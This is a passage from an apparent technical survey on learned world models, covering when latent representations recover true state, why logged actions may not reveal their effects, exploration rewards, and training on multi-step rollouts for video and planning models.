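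They call the set of observed variables that a latent affects its *footprint*. They prove that this procedure finds the individual latents, up to their order and sign, if linear recovery holds and two further conditions are met. First, no two latents may have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another, as with the cup and the lighting. Second, no fixed mixture of latents may cancel an effect in every state, since otherwise a wrong rotation could also have few effects.

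In practice nobody knows how each pixel depends on each latent, so the method, DSReg, estimates it. Around each of $m$ points in latent space, it fits a linear map $B_a$ from small changes in the latent to changes in the observation. It then chooses the rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^m \|B_aR^\top\|_1.$$

This is the average total size of the effects, used in place of their number because it is easier to optimise. Rotating the latents doesn't change the LeJEPA loss, so DSReg can be applied to an encoder that is already trained. A linear probe can still recover as much from the rotated latents as before.

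In simulated worlds where each variable had a distinct footprint, DSReg recovered the individual variables almost perfectly. When two variables had the same footprint, it recovered the pair but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. It also improved results on six tests in which a program could use only a few latents, including image editing, control and the detection of surprising events. Its input in those tests was a rotated copy of the true state, but it also performed better in every run of three tests that used encoders trained on images.

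The condition on footprints may be harder to meet in ordinary video than these results suggest. If two balls can each roll anywhere in the picture, each affects every pixel at some time, so their footprints are identical and the theorem doesn't apply. DSReg might still separate them, because it measures effects locally, but this isn't guaranteed. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

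### Where the transition comes from

A world model for control also has to learn what each action does, which the LeJEPA theorem leaves out, and SIGReg doesn't help with that directly. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple system with a linear encoder $W$ and a linear transition $A$, trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\|AWy_t - Wy_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{Cov}(Wy)-I\|^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the observation and the loss doesn't adjust the encoder through the target $Wy_{t+1}$. The second term doesn't contain $A$, so its gradient with respect to $A$ is zero. For any given encoder, the best transition is an ordinary regression of the next latent on the current one, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalty can affect the transition only by changing the encoder.

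This doesn't contradict the LeJEPA theorem, in which the loss determines the encoder and the correct transition follows from having the correct state. When Klindt and colleagues trained a linear predictor alongside the encoder, it learned almost exactly the right transition. They have no guarantee for a flexible predictor, which could in principle compensate for a distorted latent, although a small nonlinear one did no harm in their test.

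Wang and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ in a small experiment with two hidden variables, using a penalty on the covariance alone rather than SIGReg. At weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the error after eight simulated steps stayed between 0.78 and 0.85, which suggests that a stronger penalty won't make long simulations more accurate once the latents have roughly the right shape. Without the penalty, the error was 1.07, 2.05 and 0.42 in three runs. The 0.42 isn't necessarily a better simulation, because the error is in the units of each encoder's own latents, and an encoder with no penalty can shrink them.

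### LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel* applies LeJEPA's method to control. It trains an encoder and an action-dependent predictor together on recorded images and actions, using only the prediction loss and SIGReg. Its latent has 192 numbers. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours.

To reach a goal given as an image, the planner encodes the current image and the goal image as latents. It then simulates many random action sequences, keeps those whose final latent is closest to the goal's latent, and samples new sequences near them. After several rounds, it carries out part of the best plan and starts again from the new image. Planning takes under a second and is about 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses about 200 times as many tokens for each image.

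*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports these success rates, in per cent. PLDM is an earlier JEPA that also learns its encoder from scratch but needs a loss with seven terms.

| Model | Two-Room: move a dot through a doorway | Reacher: position an arm | Push-T: push a block into place | Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 |
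| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |

LeWorldModel does worst relative to the other models in Two-Room, the simplest of the four worlds. *LeWorldModel* suggests that the SIGReg penalty may be the cause. Two numbers describe the dot's position, but the penalty requires the latent to vary independently in 192 directions. The encoder can only fill the remaining directions with complicated functions of the position or with irrelevant details of the image. The LeJEPA theorem doesn't cover this case, because the latent has more dimensions than the world.

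A narrower latent may leave out something useful, so narrowing it isn't a simple remedy. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, note that SIGReg treats all coordinates alike, so it doesn't train the encoder to put the most predictive information in particular coordinates. They trained the predictor to work from only the first few coordinates, varying how many during training, and adjusted the penalty to match. The planner then used 56 per cent fewer coordinates on average, and success rates rose by up to about 7 percentage points.

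Probes show that LeWorldModel's latent holds much of the state in Push-T. A linear probe's estimates of the block's position had a correlation of 0.986 with the true values. For the block's angle, the correlation was 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.990 with a nonlinear one. The latent therefore encodes the angle, but not linearly, which is unsurprising because angles wrap around.

The model's prediction error also rose after some violations of physics. The rise was sharp in all three worlds tested when an object suddenly jumped to a new place, but smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour.

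Finer details were recovered less reliably. In the Cube task, a decoder trained afterwards turned simulated latents back into images, which showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve the gripper's angle. The encoder, the predictor or the decoder could have introduced the error. LeWorldModel trails DINO-WM by 12 points on this task, but nobody has shown that the lost angle information is the reason.

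### A good latent can still mislead a planner

LeWorldModel's planner uses the distance between two latents to measure how much of the task remains. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a reproduction of the model in Two-Room, where it reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, those with more accurate one-step predictions were better at reaching near goals, but the least accurate version was the best at reaching far ones. The paper attributes the failure to the planner's objective and concludes that the model already contained what was needed.

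A perfect encoder wouldn't remove this difficulty. In Two-Room, a point just behind the wall is close in a straight line but far away through the door. Even if the latent were an exact rotation of the dot's true position, the planner would still use the misleading straight-line distance. Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem guarantees only that planning in the latent is as good as planning with the same cost in the true state, and here that cost is poor. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) makes the same criticism of latent distance and adds that the penalty puts noise into the latent. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the simulated trajectory, even with a perfect predictor.

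In *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared many design choices for planners of this kind. They used frozen encoders, so their results concern the predictor and the search rather than whether the representation recovers the state. Planning sometimes failed even with models that could accurately simulate many actions. Random search was the best planner overall. Following the slope of the latent distance worked well when the arm could move directly towards its goal, but it got stuck in mazes and around walls.

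Giving the predictor two frames instead of one made a large difference, because one frame doesn't reveal velocity. Direct measurements of the robot's position also helped. With images alone, the arm often reached its goal quickly and then oscillated around it, which suggests that the visual latent was too imprecise to guide the arm over the last small distance. Larger networks helped on recordings of real robots but not in simulated worlds.

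Plans were also better with DINO encoders, which learn from still images, than with V-JEPA encoders, which learn by predicting latents in video. Terver and colleagues attribute this to DINO's more detailed information about where objects are. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* found that a newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, was the most consistent of five encoders, so the disadvantage may be specific to the earlier V-JEPA encoders rather than a problem with latent prediction in general.

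## What must the data contain for a model to learn what actions do?

Even with an encoder that recovers the true state, a model has to learn what actions do. It can learn this only from recorded actions and what followed them, and some recordings, however long, don't contain enough information.

Suppose a room has a unit that can heat and cool. The state $s$ is how many degrees the room is above its target temperature, and the action $a$ is how hard the unit heats, with negative values for cooling. From one step to the next,

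$$s' = 0.9\,s + 0.5\,a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. A thermostat always sets $a = -0.8\,s$, so in the log $s' = 0.9\,s - 0.4\,s + \varepsilon = 0.5\,s + \varepsilon$. A room with a broken unit, where actions do nothing and half the difference disappears by itself, would produce the same log. So would a room with coefficients 0.1 and −0.5, where heating cools the air. In fact, every rule $s' = \alpha s + \beta a + \varepsilon$ with $\alpha - 0.8\beta = 0.5$ fits equally well.

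Neither more data from the same thermostat nor a different loss would help, because all these models give the same distribution over next states, and over whole simulations, as long as the thermostat runs. Their predictions differ if someone switches the unit off when the room is 10 degrees too warm. One step later, the real room will be about 9 degrees too warm, but the broken-unit model predicts 5.

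If the thermostat now adds a random amount $e$ to each action, with mean 0 and variance $v$, the next state becomes $0.5\,s + 0.5\,e + \varepsilon$. The broken-unit model still predicts $0.5\,s$, so its squared error rises by $0.25\,v$ and the model no longer minimizes the loss. Any nonzero $v$ is enough in principle, but a small one gives weak evidence. If $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the broken-unit model's loss is only 0.0025 higher than the true model's, and it takes about 10,000 steps to estimate the effect of heating with a standard error of 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, about 100 steps give the same precision.

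The original thermostat's actions also varied a great deal, but only with the temperature. The data must contain different actions taken in the same state, though these needn't be chosen at random. If an engineer sometimes ran the thermostat at $a = -0.3\,s$, that part of the log would give a second equation, $\alpha - 0.3\beta = 0.75$, and solving the two equations together would give $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

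### Learning the state and the actions together

Control engineers call inputs *persistently exciting* if they vary in enough ways for a learner to work out how a system responds. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical results assume the learner sees the state. The paper combines these results with the LeJEPA theorem, which covers recovering the state from observations but not learning the effects of actions.

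In their world, the hidden state $z$ consists of bell-curve variables, and each observation $x$ shows all of them through an unknown distortion. The state follows $z' = Az + Ba + \xi$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ give the effects of the state and the action and $\xi$ is noise. An encoder $h$ and a predictor $F$ are trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x') - F(h(x),a)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

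Two quantities determine whether this works. Writing $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest variance in any direction, they are

$$m_{\text{state}}=\lambda_{\min}(R)-\lambda_{\max}(R)^2,\qquad m_{\text{action}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(a\mid z)]\big),$$

where $R$ is the covariance of $Az+Ba$, the part of the next state that is predictable.

$m_{\text{state}}$ is positive if the least predictable direction of the state is more predictable than any purely nonlinear function of the state. Otherwise the encoder might encode the nonlinear function instead. The earlier pair of variables, one slow with a correlation of 0.99 between steps and one fast with 0.9, fails this condition because the square of the slow variable is more predictable than the fast variable. The predictable share of variance is 0.98 for the slow variable, 0.96 for its square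 and 0.81 for the fast variable. $m_{\text{action}}$ is the amount by which actions vary, given the state, in the direction where they vary least. For the thermostat it is $v$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both are positive, every optimum recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection $Q$, and the predictor gives the correct average next state, $Q(Az+Ba)$, for every state and action. This holds even for actions far from the usual ones, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and bell-curve variation, which gives every action some probability. A real log would not contain most of those unusual actions.

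They also show that for any $\delta$ there is a predictor whose loss on the logged policy is only $\delta$ above the minimum, but whose error is $\delta/m_{\text{action}}$ on actions that vary by a full unit around the policy's usual choice. When $m_{\text{action}}$ is small, that error is much larger than $\delta$. In the broken-unit model with $v=0.01$, for example, the excess loss on the log is 0.0025 and the error on the more varied actions is 0.25, a hundred times as large. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but so small a difference in loss does little to prevent it.

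Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with two hidden variables, four distortions and 100,000 transitions per run. They kept the overall variance of the actions fixed and changed only how much of it was independent of the state. When none of it was independent, the model predicted the results of the policy's own actions accurately but made large errors on other actions. Its encoder still recovered the state well, so a probe for the state would not have revealed the problem. As the independent share grew, the model learned the separate effects of state and action. A planner that used the model to choose among 210 action sequences also ended up closer to its goals, with almost no error when the independent share was highest.

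A separate test varied $m_{\text{state}}$ instead. A positive value is enough for recovery, but errors changed smoothly as $m_{\text{state}}$ passed through zero, so zero isn't a sharp boundary.

### Recovering each variable separately

A rotation can still leave the hidden variables mixed, as with the robot whose latent combined a cup's position with a knife's. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, show that actions can remove this ambiguity too. In their setting each hidden variable has its own noise and depends on the action and on some of the previous variables, and these dependencies need not be linear. The objective is

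$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z'\mid z,a)\big]-\lambda H(z'),$$

where $z$ now stands for the latent and $H$ is its entropy, which prevents collapse by rewarding latents that are spread out.

Data from different actions can help a model separate variables that it might otherwise mix. Suppose two variables have independent noise, with variances of 1 and 1 under one action and 1 and 4 under another. Under the first action, a latent that stores their sum and difference fits as well as one that stores each variable separately, because the sum and difference are also uncorrelated. Under the second, the sum and difference have a correlation of −0.6. A transition model that treats the latent's coordinates as independent given the past can't fit that correlation, so the mixed latent has a higher loss.

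Liu, Huang and Shi prove that every optimum recovers each of $d$ variables separately, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each, if at least $2d+1$ actions change the transition probabilities in sufficiently different ways. The condition concerns the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each variable's next value. With bell-curve noise, the second derivative is minus one over the variance, so if actions shift only the average and not the variance, the second derivatives never change. They are half of the quantities that must vary, so the condition fails however many actions there are. It therefore fails for the heated room and for every world that Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers.

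| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu, Huang and Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Linear, with bell-curve noise | Any smooth dependence on earlier variables and the action |
| Effect of actions on noise | None | Needed, if the noise follows a bell curve |
| What the actions must do | Vary in every direction when the state is fixed | Change the dynamics in at least $2d+1$ sufficiently different ways |
| What every optimum recovers | The state up to a rotation or reflection, and the average effect of every action | Each variable separately, up to order and rescaling |

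Both theorems require a single observation to determine the whole state, so they guarantee nothing when a camera misses part of it. They also assume that nothing hidden influences both the action and its outcome, so they don't cover data from the expert who knows which box holds the prize. Choosing actions at random would avoid the second problem, because a random choice can't depend on hidden information.

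To apply their theorem, Liu, Huang and Shi built action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), whose predictor outputs a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate, both depending on the action. In simulations, the average correlation between each true variable and its matched latent coordinate rose from 0.857 with five different action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The method recovered the true variables less well when actions changed only the means or only the variances. Even with a correlation of about 0.96, it was less successful at identifying which variables affect which others, with an F1 score of about 0.70 out of 1 at best.

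They also ran tests on images from four control tasks. In one task, a nonlinear probe could recover almost all the state from an earlier JEPA's latent ($R^2=0.989$), but the average correlation for individual variables was only 0.485. A-JEPA separated the variables better in all four. They also trained A-JEPA on videos of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others, where its 20-step predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.90. That score compares predicted latents with encoded ones, so it doesn't show that the latents held the new robots' true state.

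Even a model with all the right probabilities can leave open what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose a loose grip and a firm grip each hold a cup half the time, and a robot drops the cup using the loose one. The firm grip would also have dropped it if the two grips fail on the same occasions, but would have held it if they fail on opposite ones. No log can distinguish these cases because each attempt uses only one grip. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result. It estimates the answer by adding the predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome, which assumes that the same disturbance would have had the same effect either way.

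### What goes wrong with expert data

Robot datasets often come from experts, who tend to do much the same thing whenever they face a given situation, so a model can predict the next frame without using the action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) tests for this by shuffling actions between examples. If the prediction error barely rises, the model has learned an average over actions.

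Ignoring actions can make a model too optimistic. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that video models trained on human demonstrations of real robot tasks often showed the robot succeeding when it had missed or dropped the object. They also collected data from robot play, in which a vision-language model kept proposing tasks and a robot control program attempted them, often unsuccessfully. With six hours of data from each source, training on play gave a lower perceptual error than training on demonstrations for missed grasps (0.066 versus 0.080) and nearly the same error for successful attempts (0.082 versus 0.084). Across 18 control programs, the success rates predicted by a model trained on play correlated at 0.88 with those on the real robot.

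In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model can learn about actions from a dataset by $I(a;s'\mid s)$, the most that knowing the action can reduce log loss. For the room it is $\tfrac12\log(1+0.25\,v)$, which is zero for the original thermostat, 0.001 when $v$ is 0.01 and 0.11 when $v$ is 1. They prove that no model can gain more than this from knowing the action, and describe it as a ceiling on any model trained on the data. But the proof covers only evaluation under the policy that produced the data, so it doesn't rule out a model whose inductive bias happens to give the right answer for other actions. The difficulty, as the thermostat shows, is that the data give no reason to prefer that model to the wrong ones.

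### Choosing actions for what they would teach

If the learner can act, it can collect the missing data itself. One way is to choose actions by their *expected information gain*, the amount by which the result should change its beliefs about the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid D,s,a,s')\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the data so far. Suppose a learner thinks the room's unit is equally likely to be working or broken. Setting $a=-0.8\,s$ gives no information, because both models predict the same result. Heating by four units more makes their predictions differ by two degrees. With noise of variance 1, this gives about half a bit of information on average, out of the one bit needed to settle the question.

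Rewarding an agent for information gain comes closer to training for accuracy directly than changing the loss on fixed data does. Any loss that depends only on the predicted next states gives the same score to every rule that fits the thermostat's log, so inductive bias determines which rule the model learns. Information gain is highest for actions where the remaining rules' predictions differ most, and each result can eliminate some of those rules. It is still a proxy, because it measures changes in the learner's beliefs rather than their distance from the truth. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that the reward falls to zero once the agent is certain enough about how the environment works.

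Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large network. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives two reasons: updating a probability distribution over millions of parameters is too expensive, and estimating the expectation requires accurate predictions of the future, which the learner doesn't have yet. A common substitute is to train $M$ networks on the same data from different starting weights and reward the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ:

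$$r(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big\|\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. Where there are plenty of data, the networks should agree.

*Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes the early systems. VIME (2016) rewarded information gain about the learned dynamics. Plan2Explore (2020) used the disagreement reward to train an exploration policy on rollouts simulated by a learned world model. The agent could therefore seek out uncertain situations it had never visited, instead of being rewarded only after reaching them by chance.

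Plan2Explore scores the disagreement at each step of a rollout separately, so a simulated trip through a maze can collect the same reward repeatedly at one uncertain junction. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the rollout already account for. It had the best overall score on 12 exploration tasks, and in one set of connected rooms it succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

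A broader comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 exploration rewards in one framework and didn't find the same advantage. Over nine settings, simple disagreement brought an average gain of 19.8 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for CIG. In Craftax, a version of the Minecraft-like Crafter, the best reward was Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, an agent that had first explored with this reward scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one that started from scratch. Both studies judged exploration by how much of the environment an agent covered or how well it later performed, and neither directly measured the world model's accuracy.

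Hansen and Wang measured predictions and planning. They trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks, then collected, in several ways, 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks. Their curiosity reward measured how much a predicted latent changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again, which is a sign of uncertainty that takes little compute.

| New data for the ten tasks | Rise in error when actions are shuffled | Planning score |
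|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.00 times | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 times | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 times | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 times | 0.362 |

Planning scores were much higher with curiosity-driven data than with data from random actions, but the model was no more sensitive to actions. The model also planned well with expert data, but this isn't evidence that narrow data are enough, since it had already learned from varied data on other tasks. The planning test also favours data from places that a successful agent visits. With random data, the score was lower than the 0.276 that a version of the model achieved without any new data.

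### Learning about the wrong things

An agent rewarded for uncertainty has no reason to prefer useful knowledge. Bateman and colleagues compared curiosity with their own method, AIM, on a simulated task where an arm pushes a block. AIM rewards a step if its result makes the chosen action easier to identify than from the state alone, and adds a bonus for reaching states that are rare in the data. The table shows the share of the arm's or block's true pixels that also belonged to it in a simulated video, over 33 steps. The test videos came from a weak policy that imitates experts and from a policy trained to push the block away from its goal.

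| Training episodes | Arm, weak policy | Block, weak policy | Arm, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 from curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 from AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |

Training on a hundred times as much expert data barely improved predictions of the arm under the weak policy, but 500 episodes from AIM nearly doubled the score. The 500 curiosity episodes improved predictions of the block but worsened predictions of the arm. Bateman and colleagues suggest that exploration can add "islands" of data too far from the rest to help. The model trained on 300,000 expert episodes was still better than the one that used AIM's episodes at predicting a block being pushed away.

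Randomness can also attract an exploring agent, because a television showing random pictures provides endless reward if the agent is rewarded simply for prediction error. The curiosity method that Bateman and colleagues tested filters out randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, but not randomness that depends on them, such as a television that shows a new random picture whenever the agent presses a button. Joseph and colleagues added an action-dependent distractor to three gridworld tasks. The success rates of methods that reward prediction error or novelty fell almost to zero, while Plan2Explore and CIG continued to succeed. With enough examples of the same noise, all the networks in an ensemble learn the same average forecast, so their disagreement disappears even though their errors remain.

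On a physical robot, informative actions may also be dangerous or expensive. A robot that has never dropped a glass would learn a lot by dropping one, but the information-gain formula includes no penalty for breaking it. Yin and colleagues limited how far each joint could move and had the robot retrieve objects that drifted towards the edge of its reach, which let it run unattended for up to eight hours. They also avoided uncertainty rewards, which need extra design and training, and accepted that much of the data would be repetitive.

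Finally, information gain can run out while the model is still wrong. Caron and colleagues' analysis assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the true dynamics. That assumption fails for networks that receive only the current horizontal position of the point moving around a circle. With enough data, these networks all learn the same poor forecast. Their disagreement falls to zero, so the agent has no reason to keep exploring.

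## Can a model be trained on the accuracy of its long simulations?

For most world models, the loss measures the error of a single step predicted from a true history, and collecting better data doesn't change that. But a planner runs the trained model for many steps on its own output, so several methods train on such simulations directly.

The simplest is a *multi-step loss*. The model starts from a recorded state, $\hat x_t = x_t$, and runs forward under the recorded actions. The loss adds up the distances between its predictions and what really followed:

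$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\|^2,\qquad \hat x_{t+k}=f(\hat x_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1}).$$

The gradient has to include each parameter's effect on the last prediction through all the earlier ones, which is calculated by *backpropagation through time*. If a rule multiplies the state by $c$ at each step, starting from 1, the prediction after eight steps is $c^8$. Its slope with respect to $c$ is $8c^7$, with one $c^7$ for each of the eight multiplications. Many methods save memory by *detaching* earlier predictions, or treating them as fixed inputs. Then only the last multiplication counts, and the slope is $c^7$. In this example detaching only makes the gradient smaller, but in a network it can also change the gradient's direction, because it leaves out the effect of early predictions on later ones.

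The gain from rollout training depends on whether the one-step model had a fault to correct. Eight-step training did not improve the earlier autoregression, because its coefficient was already right, but rollout training reduced a learned robot simulator's long-horizon error. The loss also compares each simulation with a single recorded future, so when several futures are possible it favours their average, as in the earlier forecast that left a ball on its ridge. Video generators need a loss that compares distributions instead.

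### Training on flawed histories

*Diffusion forcing* trains a model without rollouts. It adds noise to every frame of a training video, each with its own random amount, and trains the network to remove it using the earlier noisy frames as history. The loss is the squared error in the noise predicted for each frame, and the gradient passes through a single denoising step. The noise is a substitute for the errors that build up in a rollout, as in the noisy-context training that kept simulated planets in their orbits. But the errors in a real rollout, such as colours that become more saturated with every frame, don't look much like random noise.

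*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) exposes a video generator to its own real flaws during training. The generator produces a whole five-second video, making each frame from the frames it has just generated, and the loss is computed on the finished video. In the main version, two other networks each estimate which changes would make the video more probable. One is a larger pretrained generator, which represents real video, and the other is trained continually on the smaller generator's output. The difference between their estimates is the gradient on the video. This gradient passes back through one denoising step of each frame, but not into the earlier frames used as history.

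This method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), reduces the KL divergence from the generator's distribution $Q$ to the target distribution $P$, after adding noise to both. Next-step log loss reduces the divergence in the other direction. Without the noise, the chain rule gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

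The histories now come from $Q$, so the loss counts errors in situations the model's own simulations reach. Both divergences are zero only when $Q=P$, so a generator without limits would end up the same under either, but a limited one might not. If the ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a generator that always rolls it left has a divergence of only 0.69 under DMD, but an infinite one under log loss. DMD therefore penalises a generator heavily for producing impossible futures and only lightly for missing possible ones.

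Huang and colleagues compared training methods that start from the same base model, using the total score on VBench:

| History during training | Loss | Generating three latent frames at a time | Generating one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frames | Denoising | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Noisy true frames | Denoising | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| True frames | DMD | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Noisy true frames | DMD | 82.76 | 80.56 |
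| The model's own frames | DMD | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one frame at a time instead of three triples the number of steps. Self Forcing's score barely fell with this change, while the other methods' scores fell by 2.2 to 5.7 points. Among models trained with DMD to generate one frame at a time, those trained on noisy histories scored 2.4 points higher than those trained on true ones, and those trained on their own frames scored 3.7 points higher still.

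VBench scores how videos look and how well they match their prompts, so these gains don't measure accuracy. The models are also trained to match a large generator rather than the real world. The DMD version uses no video data, and another version trains on 70,000 clips made by that generator. A model that matched the generator perfectly would reproduce its mistakes about physics.

The training videos are also short. *Rolling Sink* (2026) notes that Self Forcing and its successors train on clips of about five or six seconds, or up to a minute in one case, and drift in longer rollouts. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026) describes training on the model's own rollouts as the most direct way to narrow the gap between training and use, but the main drawback of this training is that the model has to generate frames one after another. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) denoises a moving window of frames together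 and also trains on frames the model generated. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes colour shifts and blurring that remain even after training has removed the gap between training and use.

Detached gradients could be another cause. *Connected Self Forcing* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the missing gradient, so that errors in later frames also affect how the generator learns to make earlier ones. In a first test on a toy series of single numbers with a known correct future, the error of ordinary Self Forcing levelled off, while that of Connected Self Forcing kept falling towards the error of full backpropagation through time.

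The video results are less clear. On four-minute videos, from a teacher-forced starting model, the average of six quality and consistency scores rose from 0.855 to 0.870, but the score for the amount of motion fell from 0.71 to 0.55, and a scene that barely moves is easier to keep consistent. From another starting model, both scores rose. On one-minute videos from that second model, full backpropagation scored 0.853, slightly below ordinary Self Forcing at 0.854. The fuller gradient clearly helped where Zhang and colleagues could measure true error, but it did not clearly help where they could score only appearance.

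Simulations can sometimes be made steadier without a new loss. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* leaves training unchanged and adds a matching step when the model produces a frame. This step either carries each visual token over from the previous frame or generates a new one, so objects duplicate or vanish less often. Agents using this method reached a return of 72.5 per cent on Craftax-classic, compared with a previous best of 67.4 per cent.

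### Rewarding measured accuracy

*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) returns to comparing predictions with what actually happened. It describes maximum likelihood as a surrogate for the accuracy that users want. The likelihood loss applies to tokens, while people look at decoded frames, and no gradient connects the two because the encoder and decoder are trained separately. The loss also scores each step given the true history. The paper's argument applies when the aim is to make individual predictions accurate. Likelihood is not a proxy when the aim is to match the distribution of recorded sequences, as the chain rule showed.

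Their method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule scores each answer. For each state and action, the model generates a group of $G$ predictions and decodes them. Each prediction's reward $R_i$ is its accuracy, or minus its error, compared with the true next state. The predictions then compete within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

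Training makes predictions with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. No gradient passes through the decoder or the accuracy measure, so any computable score can serve as the reward.

They first trained language models to predict the next state of text games, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

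| Model | Action changes nothing | Action changes the state | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, supervised training | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| The same after RLVR | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, supervised training | 65.9 | 31.3 | 51.8 |
| The same after RLVR | 83.1 | 40.3 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

Most of the gain came from actions that change nothing. The larger model overtook GPT-4 overall but was still 11 points behind it on actions that change something, which matter more to a planner. On web pages, the F1 score for predicted changes rose from 49.9 to 65.1, and an agent that used the model to choose its clicks completed 14.3 per cent of tasks, up from 12.1 per cent.

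The video model predicted a robot's camera images. Its reward combined pixel error with LPIPS, a perceptual error based on image features from a pretrained network. In multi-step prediction, squared error fell from 0.659 to 0.486 and LPIPS from 14.8 to 13.4 (both multiplied by 100). This took a few hundred training steps, whereas LPIPS was still 14.5 after 150,000 more steps of likelihood training.

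Part of the gain came from repeating frames less often. About a fifth of the tokens in a frame are the same as in the frame before, and the original model often took the shortcut of repeating frames. RLVR reduced the repetition rate from 48.6 to 9.9 per cent. Resampling the original model until its prediction had no repeats produced only about a third of the improvement, so the rest had other causes.

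The reward can favour the wrong distribution when the future is uncertain. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and a prediction scores 1 if it matches the weather and 0 otherwise. A model that simulates rain 70 per cent of the time scores $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ on average, while one that always simulates rain averages 0.7. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

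A loss of variety would also fit another of Wu and colleagues' results. A single prediction after RLVR was better than the original model's best of five, but with 100 attempts the original model's best prediction was better.

### Ways to score a world model

Engineers can use many different scores to evaluate a world model or reward it during training. Squared error compares pixels, so a sharp object in slightly the wrong place can score worse than a blur. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts, but it still compares the prediction with a single recorded future. FVD compares the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of real ones, so it doesn't test whether any particular video is correct. Engineers can also use vision-language models to check whether a video follows its instructions or looks physically possible. Other tests use the world model for its intended purpose, such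 as planning a task or estimating how well a robot's control program would perform.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a position paper from June 2026, rank such tests by how directly they bear on decisions:

| Level | What the test asks | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | FVD, human preference |
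| L1 | Does it match the recorded future? | Squared error, LPIPS |
| L2 | Does it match the instruction? | Judgement by a vision-language model |
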